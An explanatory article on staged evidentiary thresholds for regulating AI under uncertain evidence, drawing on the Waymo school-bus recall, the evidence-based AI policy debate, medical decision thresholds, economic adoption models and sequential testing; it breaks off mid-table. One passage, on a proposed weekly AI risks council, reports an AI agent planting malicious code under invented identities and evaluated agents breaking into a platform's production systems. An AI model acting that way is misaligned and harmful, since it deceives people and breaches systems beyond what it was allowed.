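# Staged evidentiary thresholds for acting on uncertain evidence of AI harm

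## What acting in stages on uncertain evidence means

A staged evidentiary threshold (or staged threshold) is a rule that allows a limited action on weak evidence of harm and requires stronger evidence for a more serious or lasting one. Courts, drug regulators and statisticians have used such rules for decades. Governments and AI companies have begun to write them too, because the first sign that an AI system is causing harm may be a single news story or an odd test result, and proof comes much later, if at all.

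An American road-safety case has most of the parts of a staged response. On 22 September 2025 a driverless taxi run by Waymo drove past a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the press reported it. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation, an inquiry that takes no cars off the road. According to its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA had only that one report, with no crash or injury, and an estimated 2,000 vehicles had the same driving system.

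If the agency had instead grounded all 2,000 cars, and the Atlanta incident had turned out to be peculiar to one street corner, that would have been a false alarm, meaning action against a harm that is not real. If it had ignored the story and the software did mishandle school buses, that would have been a miss, meaning a failure to act against a real harm. Even when the agency acts correctly, harm can continue until it does. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the start of a harm and the action against it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, traces the fault to software that the company first released on 20 August. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, dates the regulator's inquiry to 17 October and Waymo's notice of a recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, to 10 December.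 The delay was therefore 58 days if one counts the inquiry as the action, or 112 if one counts the recall notice.

In between, the school district of Austin, Texas, had gathered more evidence. It documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, five of them after the company had written to say that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave the buses. This pause would have been a provisional measure, a limited action that someone takes before the facts are settled and intends to review. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused the pause but agreed to a software recall. The district and the company had much the same evidence but disagreed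 about what it justified. The NTSB later investigated further incidents with Austin school buses from January 2026.

One news story was enough to open the inquiry. That lower standard of evidence is the first-stage threshold. The second-stage threshold is the higher standard the authority uses to decide whether to extend the limited action, make it permanent or withdraw it. A complete rule for the Austin buses would have set in advance how many incidents justify a pause at school hours and what would lift it. It would also have set the default on expiry, which is what happens to the pause if the second-stage evidence is never found.

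### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to potential harm. The report drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no policy recommendations.

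Speed is only part of the explanation. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in the science and to information that developers have and outsiders lack, since companies decide much of what anyone else sees. On the scientific side, some evidence cannot exist before release. They cite a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so a regulator who insisted on benchmark evidence would have found nothing wrong. Companies under competitive pressure may also invest too little in safety even when the evidence is in, a problem that better science would not fix.

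The dilemma looks sharpest when acting and waiting are the only two choices and each is final. Much of the danger in acting early is that a measure may become entrenched, which is less likely if it lapses unless somebody renews it. Waiting is only worthwhile if evidence arrives in the meantime. In the Waymo case, some of it arrived because the regulator asked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to the company, sought to establish the scope of the problem and find similar incidents. An inquiry like this is itself an action, but it imposes little burden and changes the evidence available for the next decision.

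### Strength of evidence, severity of harm, weight of action

People arguing about early action often conflate three things that vary independently: the strength of the evidence, how severe the harm would be, and the weight of the proposed action. Weight here means how much people must give up, how many people the action binds and how hard it is to undo. A pause during school hours, for example, weighs less than a ban.

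In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companies whose chatbots serve children and teenagers as companions, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*. The possible harm was very grave, and one commissioner pointed to the suicide of a sixteen-year-old who had used ChatGPT. The evidence was mixed and largely unconfirmed. Another commissioner expressed concern about "reports", some of them about what companies' own employees might have warned (The Washington Times, 2025). The FTC took light action, ordering the companies to hand over information but leaving the chatbots running.

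Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would do so, but the companies acted because they could not exclude an extreme harm. Their response was an intermediate one, between withholding the models and releasing them as they had released earlier ones.

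Some arguments on both sides fail because they confuse the strength of the evidence, the severity of the harm and the weight of the action. "There is little evidence" describes only the strength of the evidence. Deciding whether to block a bill also requires knowing how bad the harm would be and what the bill would make companies do. Similarly, repeating "it could kill thousands" emphasizes how severe the harm would be but does not make it more probable. A severe harm can justify acting on weaker evidence, and a weighty action requires stronger evidence. How far each consideration moves the threshold depends on how bad it would be to act needlessly or to fail to act when needed.

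### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, seventeen academics, including Bommasani and Arora, published a short statement titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* amid a debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, because significant legislation without a clear understanding of its target may do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

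The rest of the statement calls for more transparency from developers, suggests that a registry of capable models might help, and calls for an early-warning system "as soon as possible", with laboratory tests before release and reports of misuse afterwards. These recommendations don't support reading the statement as advice to wait. It also proposes a blueprint that maps conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses. People who disagree about how likely AI-driven cyberattacks are could still agree beforehand on what to do if a model shows a given capability. The statement never defines "highly committal", so it is unclear which measures that important phrase covers.

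In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence needed to meet it. If a government may not require disclosure until it has evidence of harm, and companies hold that evidence, it may never get it. They add that the existing evidence is biased in predictable ways, because researchers study what is easy to measure and what has happened before, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. They also object that five of the statement's seventeen signatories had not disclosed their ties to industry, which is a fair criticism but does not weaken the statement's argument.

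Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They argue that limited understanding of AI risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen process measures, including registration of the largest models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A government can adopt any of these without first deciding which AI risks are real.

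They answer the charge that the measures are burdensome by saying that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding of them. They answer the charge that gathering information leads to heavier rules by saying that it will do so only if the information persuades people. The second reply is better. The first overlooks smaller developers and assumes that process rules are light by nature. Whether a rule governs process or substance is a good first guess at how burdensome it is, but some process rules are heavy. For example, a rule that no model may go on sale until an outside assessor has reported on it is a process rule by this definition, and it is a heavy one if the assessor takes six months.

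The two camps have since moved closer. By July 2025, much of the 2024 group was recommending policies to produce evidence faster, through testing before release, public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. The group also conceded that calls for evidence had sometimes been used to excuse inaction, and it pointed to the "if-then" protocols of fiscal and disaster policy, which set in advance how to respond to a given finding. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

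Other views are harder to reconcile with acting in stages. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". A stricter view gives no weight in policy to evidence that would fail ordinary scientific scrutiny. Its supporters argue that people can find "limited evidence" for anything, including creationism, and that without a fixed bar a sufficiently frightening story would justify any measure. That danger is real, but a preliminary study that nobody has had time to check is still some evidence, and it should shift an honest estimate at least a little. People who hold the strict view can also accept that a suggestive early result is a good reason to pay for more research. If they do, they already accept a lower bar for funding research than for other actions.

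Recent events support the worry about false alarms. Lawfare reports that, in response to the security risks of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, some officials suggested requiring licences before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove models safe first, as drug makers must do with drugs. The government then shut off public access to Mythos over a vulnerability that, Anthropic claimed, many openly available models shared. If Anthropic was right, the shutdown removed little of the danger.

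### A weekly AI risks council

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, thinks misses are the greater danger. MeriTalk reported that, while in office, she urged the country to settle quickly how it would regulate AI. In August 2026 she proposed a mechanism in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, published in the Oman Observer. She was responding to two incidents. An Anthropic agent had tried to plant malicious code in open-source software under invented identities, and a swarm of OpenAI agents under evaluation had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took several days to realise that the agents were its own. Neither incident did consequential harm, which Easterly thinks makes them easy to dismiss.

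Easterly wants the federal government to convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the frontier laboratories and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones, and consider the most dangerous plausible scenario these signals could point to. After each meeting, the council would produce a classified assessment that sets out the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in that evidence and concrete steps to take. A single White House official would receive the assessment and be accountable for what happens next, with authority to order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. She says none of this needs a new agency or statute.

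This works well as a first stage. Easterly grants that not every warning warrants drastic action, and the routine power described in the article, ordering a test, imposes little burden and yields evidence. But the proposal lacks a second stage, since it does not specify what finding would justify restricting a model or when to close a file. A group that asks every week for the most dangerous plausible story will find one every week. Without a rule for dropping stories, it will accumulate false alarms or its readers will stop listening. By November 2026 the White House had an AI task force, but CISA had no visible part in it. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that CISA's absence could hamper the group's work with critical infrastructure operators.

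### Where the positions could meet

Most of these people already hold two thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for highly committal policy and want monitoring now. Casper and colleagues would accept thin evidence as a reason to delay a ban but not a reporting duty. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, wants the government to prepare at once for the risks of advanced AI without onerous regulation. They disagree largely about which actions need which evidence, and under a staged threshold everyone has to write that down. They would have to say, for example, whether compulsory registration is a light step. Casper and colleagues think its worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, while Casado's test, read literally, would rule it out as a departure from the existing regime. This question is narrower and easier to answer than whether to "act on AI risk".

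Somebody also has to judge when the evidence has met the higher standard. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI has no established way of forming scientific consensus for policymakers, and wants NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, to provide one modeled on the UN's climate panel. The paper predates the UN's own scientific panel on AI. The climate panel reports about every five years, while Easterly's council would meet every week. Weekly meetings could suit decisions to start a provisional measure, and a slower schedule could suit decisions to make it permanent, but five years would be far too long to leave a provisional measure on AI in place.

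Staging also depends on harms that give some warning. Casper and colleagues recall the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Under a rule that counted only accidents, there would have been no evidence to act on before the explosion. But engineers had warned that cold weather could compromise the shuttle's seals, according to Easterly's article, and a first stage that accepted engineering arguments as well as casualties could have used that warning. Without such warnings, the catastrophe itself may be the second-stage evidence. People who expect harms that come without warning will reasonably want a first stage that can do more than order a test.

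Other fields have had to settle these details in practice. In American collective lawsuits over pay, many courts have granted preliminary certification under a lenient standard of evidence so that potential members could be notified, then decided on a fuller record whether the members could proceed as a group. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a drug for a serious disease to be sold based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, and expects further trials to confirm that patients benefit. In sequential statistical testing, an analyst examines the data as they arrive and stops when the evidence crosses a boundary fixed in advance.

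## How the costs of error set the threshold for each stage

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes their "therapeutic threshold" as the probability at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. The threshold varies widely between diseases. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain before they start chemotherapy. An authority that suspects an AI system of causing harm faces the same problem and can use the same arithmetic.

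Let p be the probability that the harm is real. If the authority acts and there is no harm, it loses C_F, the cost of a false alarm. If it acts and the harm is real, it avoids a net loss of C_M, which is the damage the measure prevents minus whatever the measure costs even when it is needed. The expected gain from acting is therefore p × C_M − (1 − p) × C_F. This is positive when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

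*The threshold model revisited* describes the medical version with four outcomes, in which a patient is either sick or healthy and either treated or untreated. C_F is the difference in outcome between not treating a healthy patient and treating one, and C_M is the difference in outcome between treating a sick patient and not treating one.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both does not change it. The formula includes only the harm that the measure would prevent, so a catastrophe that a licensing rule would do nothing to stop does not help justify the rule.

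### One belief, two answers

Suppose a temporary restriction on an AI product costs $2 million if it is needless and saves $50 million if it is needed. A permanent ban costs $100 million if needless and saves $150 million if needed. An official thinks there is a 15% chance that the harm is real.

| Measure | Loss if needless | Net loss avoided if needed | Threshold | Expected result at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
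| Temporary restriction | 2 | 50 | 3.8% | gain of 5.8 |
| Permanent ban | 100 | 150 | 40% | loss of 62.5 |

The official should restrict the product rather than ban it, because a ban saves three times as much as the restriction if the harm is real but loses fifty times as much if it is not. This choice is consistent, although critics often treat a provisional measure as an admission of doubt ("if you really believed it was dangerous, you would ban it").

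Once the restriction is in place, the authority should compare the ban with the restriction, rather than with doing nothing, which was the comparison used to get the 40% threshold. Moving from the restriction to the ban increases the loss by 98 if the harm is not real and reduces it by 100 if it is, so the ban is better only when the probability that the harm is real is above 98/198, or about 49.5%. An authority that still uses the 40% threshold will ban too early whenever its estimate falls between 40% and 49.5%. In general, a good first-stage measure raises the second-stage threshold because it has already removed some of the danger. To get from 15% to 49.5%, the official would need evidence about 5.5 times as probable if the harm is real as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of about 5.5).

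### What information is worth

So far the authority decides once, using only what it already knows. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that in 1980 Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test, which gives two thresholds. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the test threshold, treats without testing if it is above the treatment threshold, and tests if it is between them. NHTSA's information request to Waymo was a test in this sense. A provisional measure can be both treatment and test if it limits the harm and produces data.

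A two-period example shows how much difference the data can make. In the first period the authority can impose the restriction or do nothing. In the second it can restrict, ban or leave the product alone, at the costs in the table. Between the periods it may receive a study, which flags 80% of harmful products and 10% of harmless ones.

If the probability of harm again starts at 15%, a flag raises it to about 59%, and the authority bans the product. Without a flag, the probability falls to just under 3.8%, and the authority lifts the restriction. The second period is then worth 9.5 on average. Without the study, the authority would keep the restriction, which is worth 5.8, so the study is worth 3.7.

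Whether that 3.7 counts in favour of restricting the product in the first period depends on where the data come from:

- If the study appears whatever the authority does, it makes no difference to the first decision, and the threshold for the restriction stays at 3.8%.
- If the study appears only because of the restriction, for example because the restriction comes with a duty to report incidents, the threshold falls to 2.4%.
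- If the restriction prevents the study, because nobody can observe a product that nobody is using, the threshold rises to 6.0%.

A provisional measure can easily stop the collection of evidence needed for the next stage, as the Austin school bus case shows. A pause during school hours would have protected the children, but it would also have ended the count of buses that Waymo cars drove past. The district would have needed another way to find out whether the software was fixed, such as trials on a closed course with a parked bus. Stating in a provisional measure where the second-stage evidence will come from is therefore valuable, and it takes little effort at the outset.

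### Irreversible harms and irreversible rules

Economists first studied the value of waiting for information in connection with wild land. If a valley may prove valuable and a dam would destroy it permanently, building now gives up the chance to use what people learn later. Leaving the valley alone gives up much less, because people can still build the dam next year. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate article by Claude Henry the same year showed that this asymmetry favours the reversible choice, even for a decision-maker who is not risk-averse. This is the irreversibility effect. The OECD defines the associated "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

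People in AI policy usually invoke the effect to argue for caution. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is a good example because nobody can recall the copies. If doing nothing in the first period would lock in a further 100 of later damage, the restriction in the earlier example prevents 150 of damage instead of 50, and its threshold falls from 3.8% to 1.3%.

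But a policy can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that policy costs may be as hard to recover as lost benefits, for instance when a rule makes firms buy equipment that has only one use. Rules also gain defenders, such as firms that have already paid to comply. Suppose the "temporary" restriction has a one-in-five chance of becoming the permanent ban. Its expected cost if needless rises from 2 to 21.6, its expected saving if needed rises from 50 to 70, and its threshold rises from about 4% to about 24%. The official who sees a 15% chance that the restriction is needed should now reject it. At that estimate, the restriction stops being worthwhile once its chance of becoming permanent exceeds about 8.5%.

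A restriction that lapses unless renewed can therefore rest on far weaker evidence than one that stays until repealed. Repeal can be slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall the American export controls on encryption software, under which the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing some. Rolling back the controls took both court rulings and executive action. Encryption later became the foundation of online banking and commerce, so the cost of keeping the controls would have been enormous, and very few people could have estimated it when the government imposed them.

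### Economic models of AI regulation under learning

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds on the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". Much of the disagreement among economists about how fast society should adopt AI is about whether this assumption holds.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which would be a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so the planner allows the least dangerous sectors to switch first and the others as confidence grows.

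Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. It also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming would fall from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

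Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly when the damage from misuse exceeds the benefits. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when the future benefits are very large, a short delay takes away only a small part of them. But in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a regulatory sandbox, Acemoglu and Lensman's term for a policy that lets the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation. It resembles a staged threshold in which the evidence for the second stage is that nothing has gone wrong yet. Relying on that evidence is reasonable if a disaster would be visible,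 but much less so if harm can build up unnoticed.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops independent learning. In this model, which has two periods, harm shows up only if people use the technology, and the more they use it the likelier it is to show. Let each unit of use bring a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt it when the probability of harm is below b/d. If the planner can withdraw it after the first period, full adoption pays below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where δ is the weight on the second period. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the proof gives a plus.)

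With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the planner adopts when the probability of harm is below 25% without learning, or below about 39% with learning. If the probability is 35%, a planner who can learn should adopt despite an expected loss in the first period, because they can stop after a bad result and continue into the second period after a good one.

The results change if nobody can withdraw the technology. With the same numbers, full adoption in the first period is best only if the probability of harm is below about 15%. At 20%, the best initial adoption level is about two-thirds. At 27%, a planner who could not learn would refuse the technology altogether, but one who can learn does best to start at a little under half. Learning by use therefore leads optimistic planners to adopt less at first and some pessimistic planners to adopt more. Gans published a later version in *Economic Policy*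 in 2025 with the same main conclusion, that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and this seems right for harms such as help with building a biological weapon, which testers can look for before release. Gans replies that laboratory tests miss effects that depend on how people respond. An AI tutor might demotivate students by making assessment harder, or open up new ways to learn, and laboratory tests won't show which. The companion chatbots in the FTC's inquiry are similar. When testers can find a harm before release, holding the product back sacrifices little information. For harms that appear only in use, a limited release with close monitoring is the better provisional measure, because a complete halt may expire without the authority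 having learned anything more.

Gans's model assumes that full adoption for one period reveals the truth with certainty, which favors experimentation. A real harm may take years to appear, however many people use the product. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for this delay by having a company and a regulator learn both from scaling a technology up and from the passage of time. The company chooses how far to scale up and cannot reverse that choice. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and may care less than society about the harms or gain more from success.

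Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as its own information changes. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If the company goes more slowly, society does not suffer, because any reason the company has to slow down is also a reason for society to want it to. The cap guarantees that the regulator does at least as well as it would by running the technology itself, whatever the company privately knows. Among the rules with the best guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway, which matters because companies will not plan around a threshold they expect the regulator to drop.

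The speed limit is close to a staged threshold with many small stages, in which the cap rises by an amount that depends on new evidence. The regulator must be able to measure scale and must start with a probability of harm, which are both demanding assumptions. The speed limit also assumes that the regulator's information comes from the technology itself, whereas a real company can choose what to reveal.

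### Whether the probabilities mean anything

All of this requires a value for p, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no one has one for human extinction caused by AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and some physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases or theory from which to calculate the risk, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the risk by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among experienced forecasters was 0.38%.

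Track records can't settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Forecasters could therefore exaggerate rare dangers a thousandfold without anyone being able to tell from their scores.

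This problem is worse when the stakes are huge, because the threshold falls towards zero as C_M grows, and then almost any probability above zero will justify almost any action. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has estimated that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk, and over 20% in some scenarios (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists justifies belief because the reward would be infinite.

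I̶t is a strong argument about extinction forecasts.

This objection is weaker against staged thresholds in general, because most of them concern harms that people can count. A regulator can estimate a rate from the 19 incidents recorded in Austin, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record.

An authority that refuses to name a probability still relies on one implicitly. If it turns down the restriction in the example, which costs 2 and might save 50, it is acting as if the chance of harm were below 3.8%. It may be right, but it owes the public the same explanation as an authority that acts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden is unequal, because a state should not limit people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good reason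 to count lost freedom as part of C_F, and so to demand more evidence for a licensing regime than for a reporting duty, but it does not justify demanding proof for both.

Narayanan and Kapoor's more damaging argument, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, is that it is uncertain whether an AI policy will help or hurt, as well as by how much. Confining powerful models to a few companies, for example, could make everyone depend on the same few systems and their flaws. The formula assumes that the measure helps if the harm is real. Suppose instead that the ban has a 70% chance of saving 150 and a 30% chance of making matters worse by 100. C_M falls to 75, and the threshold for choosing the ban over doing nothing rises from 40% to 57%. If the ban is equally likely to help or hurt, and by the same amount, no probability of harm justifies it.

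Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, across a wide range of beliefs, and should make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. The policies they list include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and research on how criminals actually use AI, all of which would serve well as first-stage measures. They disagree with a staged rule about the later stages, because they reject restrictions on AI development that such a rule would keep in reserve.

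### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is the older approach to uncertain harm. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require regulators to block an activity until someone shows it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks. Keeping a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. People believe it gives an answer only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

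A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair those flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan note that freely available tools have for years found vulnerabilities at a scale no human could match, and that these became core tools of defence. A regulator who withholds a new model as a precaution may therefore leave hospitals and power grids exposed to attack.

Sunstein's objection defeats a principle that counts only the harms of acting or only the harms of waiting. The cost-ratio rule still gives an answer because it counts both, with the hospitals' exposure in C_F and the attackers' gain in C_M. The rule keeps the precautionary tradition's claim that a 4% chance can be enough to justify acting, but drops the claim that it always is. The mild Rio version is compatible with this but incomplete, since it rules out one excuse for waiting without specifying how much evidence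 a measure needs.

The objection keeps some force where C_F and C_M could both be catastrophic and nobody can estimate either, because the rule then cannot set a threshold. A staged response still helps a little, since a short, narrow measure is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself. Kapoor and Narayanan ask for a stronger justification when a measure rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal process of government. Even a short emergency order that keeps a model from everyone could meet all three conditions and so need that stronger justification.

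### Deciding with a range

If the authority has only a range of probabilities, it can still compare the whole range with the threshold. The tournament's range of 0.25% to 12% concerned extinction, but it illustrates honest disagreement. The ban's threshold of 40% is above the entire range, so everyone whose estimate falls within it should reject the ban, even if they don't agree on a number. The restriction's threshold of 3.8% is inside the range, so the disagreement affects whether to impose the restriction.

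The same range of probabilities can be used to sort other measures. Someone who puts the probability at 0.25% will accept a measure only if it prevents at least 399 times as much loss as it causes when needless. At 12%, the required ratio is a little over 7. Everyone in this range should therefore support a measure with a ratio above 399, and nobody should support one with a ratio below 7. A reporting duty that imposes little burden might well have a ratio above 399 if the harm is grave.

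For a measure in between, the authority needs a further rule. One option is minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst mistake is smaller. Failing to impose the restriction forgoes an expected 4.2 if the truth is 12%, while imposing it wastes an expected 1.9 if the truth is 0.25%, so the authority would impose it. For a choice between acting and not acting, this rule is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range, here about 6%. Its weakness is that anyone who can get an extreme estimate admitted to the range can move the midpoint. Somebody has to decide which estimates to include, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasters apply fully to that decision.

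The costs are uncertain too. If each cost in the original example could be half or double its stated value, the threshold for the restriction lies between 1% and 14%, so a belief of 15% clears it in every case. The threshold for choosing the ban over doing nothing lies between 14% and 73%, and 15% clears it only if almost all the costs favour the ban. Bad estimates matter much less when choosing light measures than heavy ones, which is a practical reason to begin with light measures.

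The range of possible values can also be too wide for any rule to guarantee success. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe from frontier AI and to delay development by no more than a year, to avoid losing the lead to a rival. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. The regulator must write rules that work at every level of productivity it cannot rule out.

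In the paper's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did safety research. At the best estimate of research productivity, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would need 17.2 months to close the gap. Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the permitted year of delay. The regulator can therefore keep both its promises, the cap on danger and the one-year limit on delay, only if research is at least 57% as productive as the best estimate, and a workable plan needs somewhat higher productivity than that. If the regulator cannot rule out lower productivity, it has to give up one of the promises.

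Li Gan's workable plan is to do the safety research first, then repeat the original development schedule with the larger supply of computing power then available. At the lowest research productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, against 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as the best estimate, the cheapest version of the plan would cost customers only 4.1%. All these figures, including the 75%, rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they only illustrate the size of the stakes. Even so, the gap between 13% and 4.1% shows what better evidence could save. That saving requires good grounds for ruling out the worst values, but not agreement on a single probability.

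## Testing evidence as it arrives

In the earlier example, a single study arrived between two decisions. Evidence about a product in use more often arrives one case at a time, and after each case the authority can act, close the file or wait for the next one. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for this choice and published it in 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

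Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two precise hypotheses, for example that an AI system causes a harmful outcome in 1% of uses or that it does so in 2%. The analyst keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are if the rate is 2% than if it is 1%. The ratio starts at 1, and after each use the analyst multiplies it by the likelihood ratio for that result. The analyst stops and concludes that the rate is 2% if the ratio reaches an upper boundary, or 1% if it falls to a lower one. Otherwise, the analyst examines another use.

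The boundaries depend on two risks. The probability of a false alarm, concluding 2% when the truth is 1%, is α. The probability of a miss, concluding 1% when the truth is 2%, is β. Wald left the choice of both to the investigator, as he explained in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, also from 1945. The approximate boundaries are

upper: (1 − β)/α  lower: β/(1 − α).

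With α at 5% and β at 10%, the upper boundary is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and the lower one is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

The upper boundary works because any series of results that ends there is at least 18 times as probable at a rate of 2% as at a rate of 1%. The test ends at that boundary 90% of the time if the rate is 2%, so it ends there at most 90%/18 = 5% of the time if the rate is 1%. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), lecture notes from MIT, proves this and the corresponding result for the lower boundary.

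### One percent or two

Each harmful outcome multiplies the ratio by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each harmless one by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. Five harmful outcomes in the first 61 uses would raise the ratio above 18, and 222 uses without any would lower it below 0.105. If the test reaches 500 uses, a total of 12 harmful outcomes would end it in favour of the 2% rate, and a total of 4 would end it in favour of the 1% rate. With 5 to 11, the analyst continues testing.

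The average length of the test is easiest to find with logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. A harmful outcome adds 0.6931 to the logarithm of the ratio, and a harmless one subtracts 0.01015. The boundaries become 2.890 and −2.251. The average number of uses equals the average endpoint divided by the average step, a result known as Wald's identity.

| True rate | Average step | Average endpoint | Average number of uses |
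|---|---|---|---|
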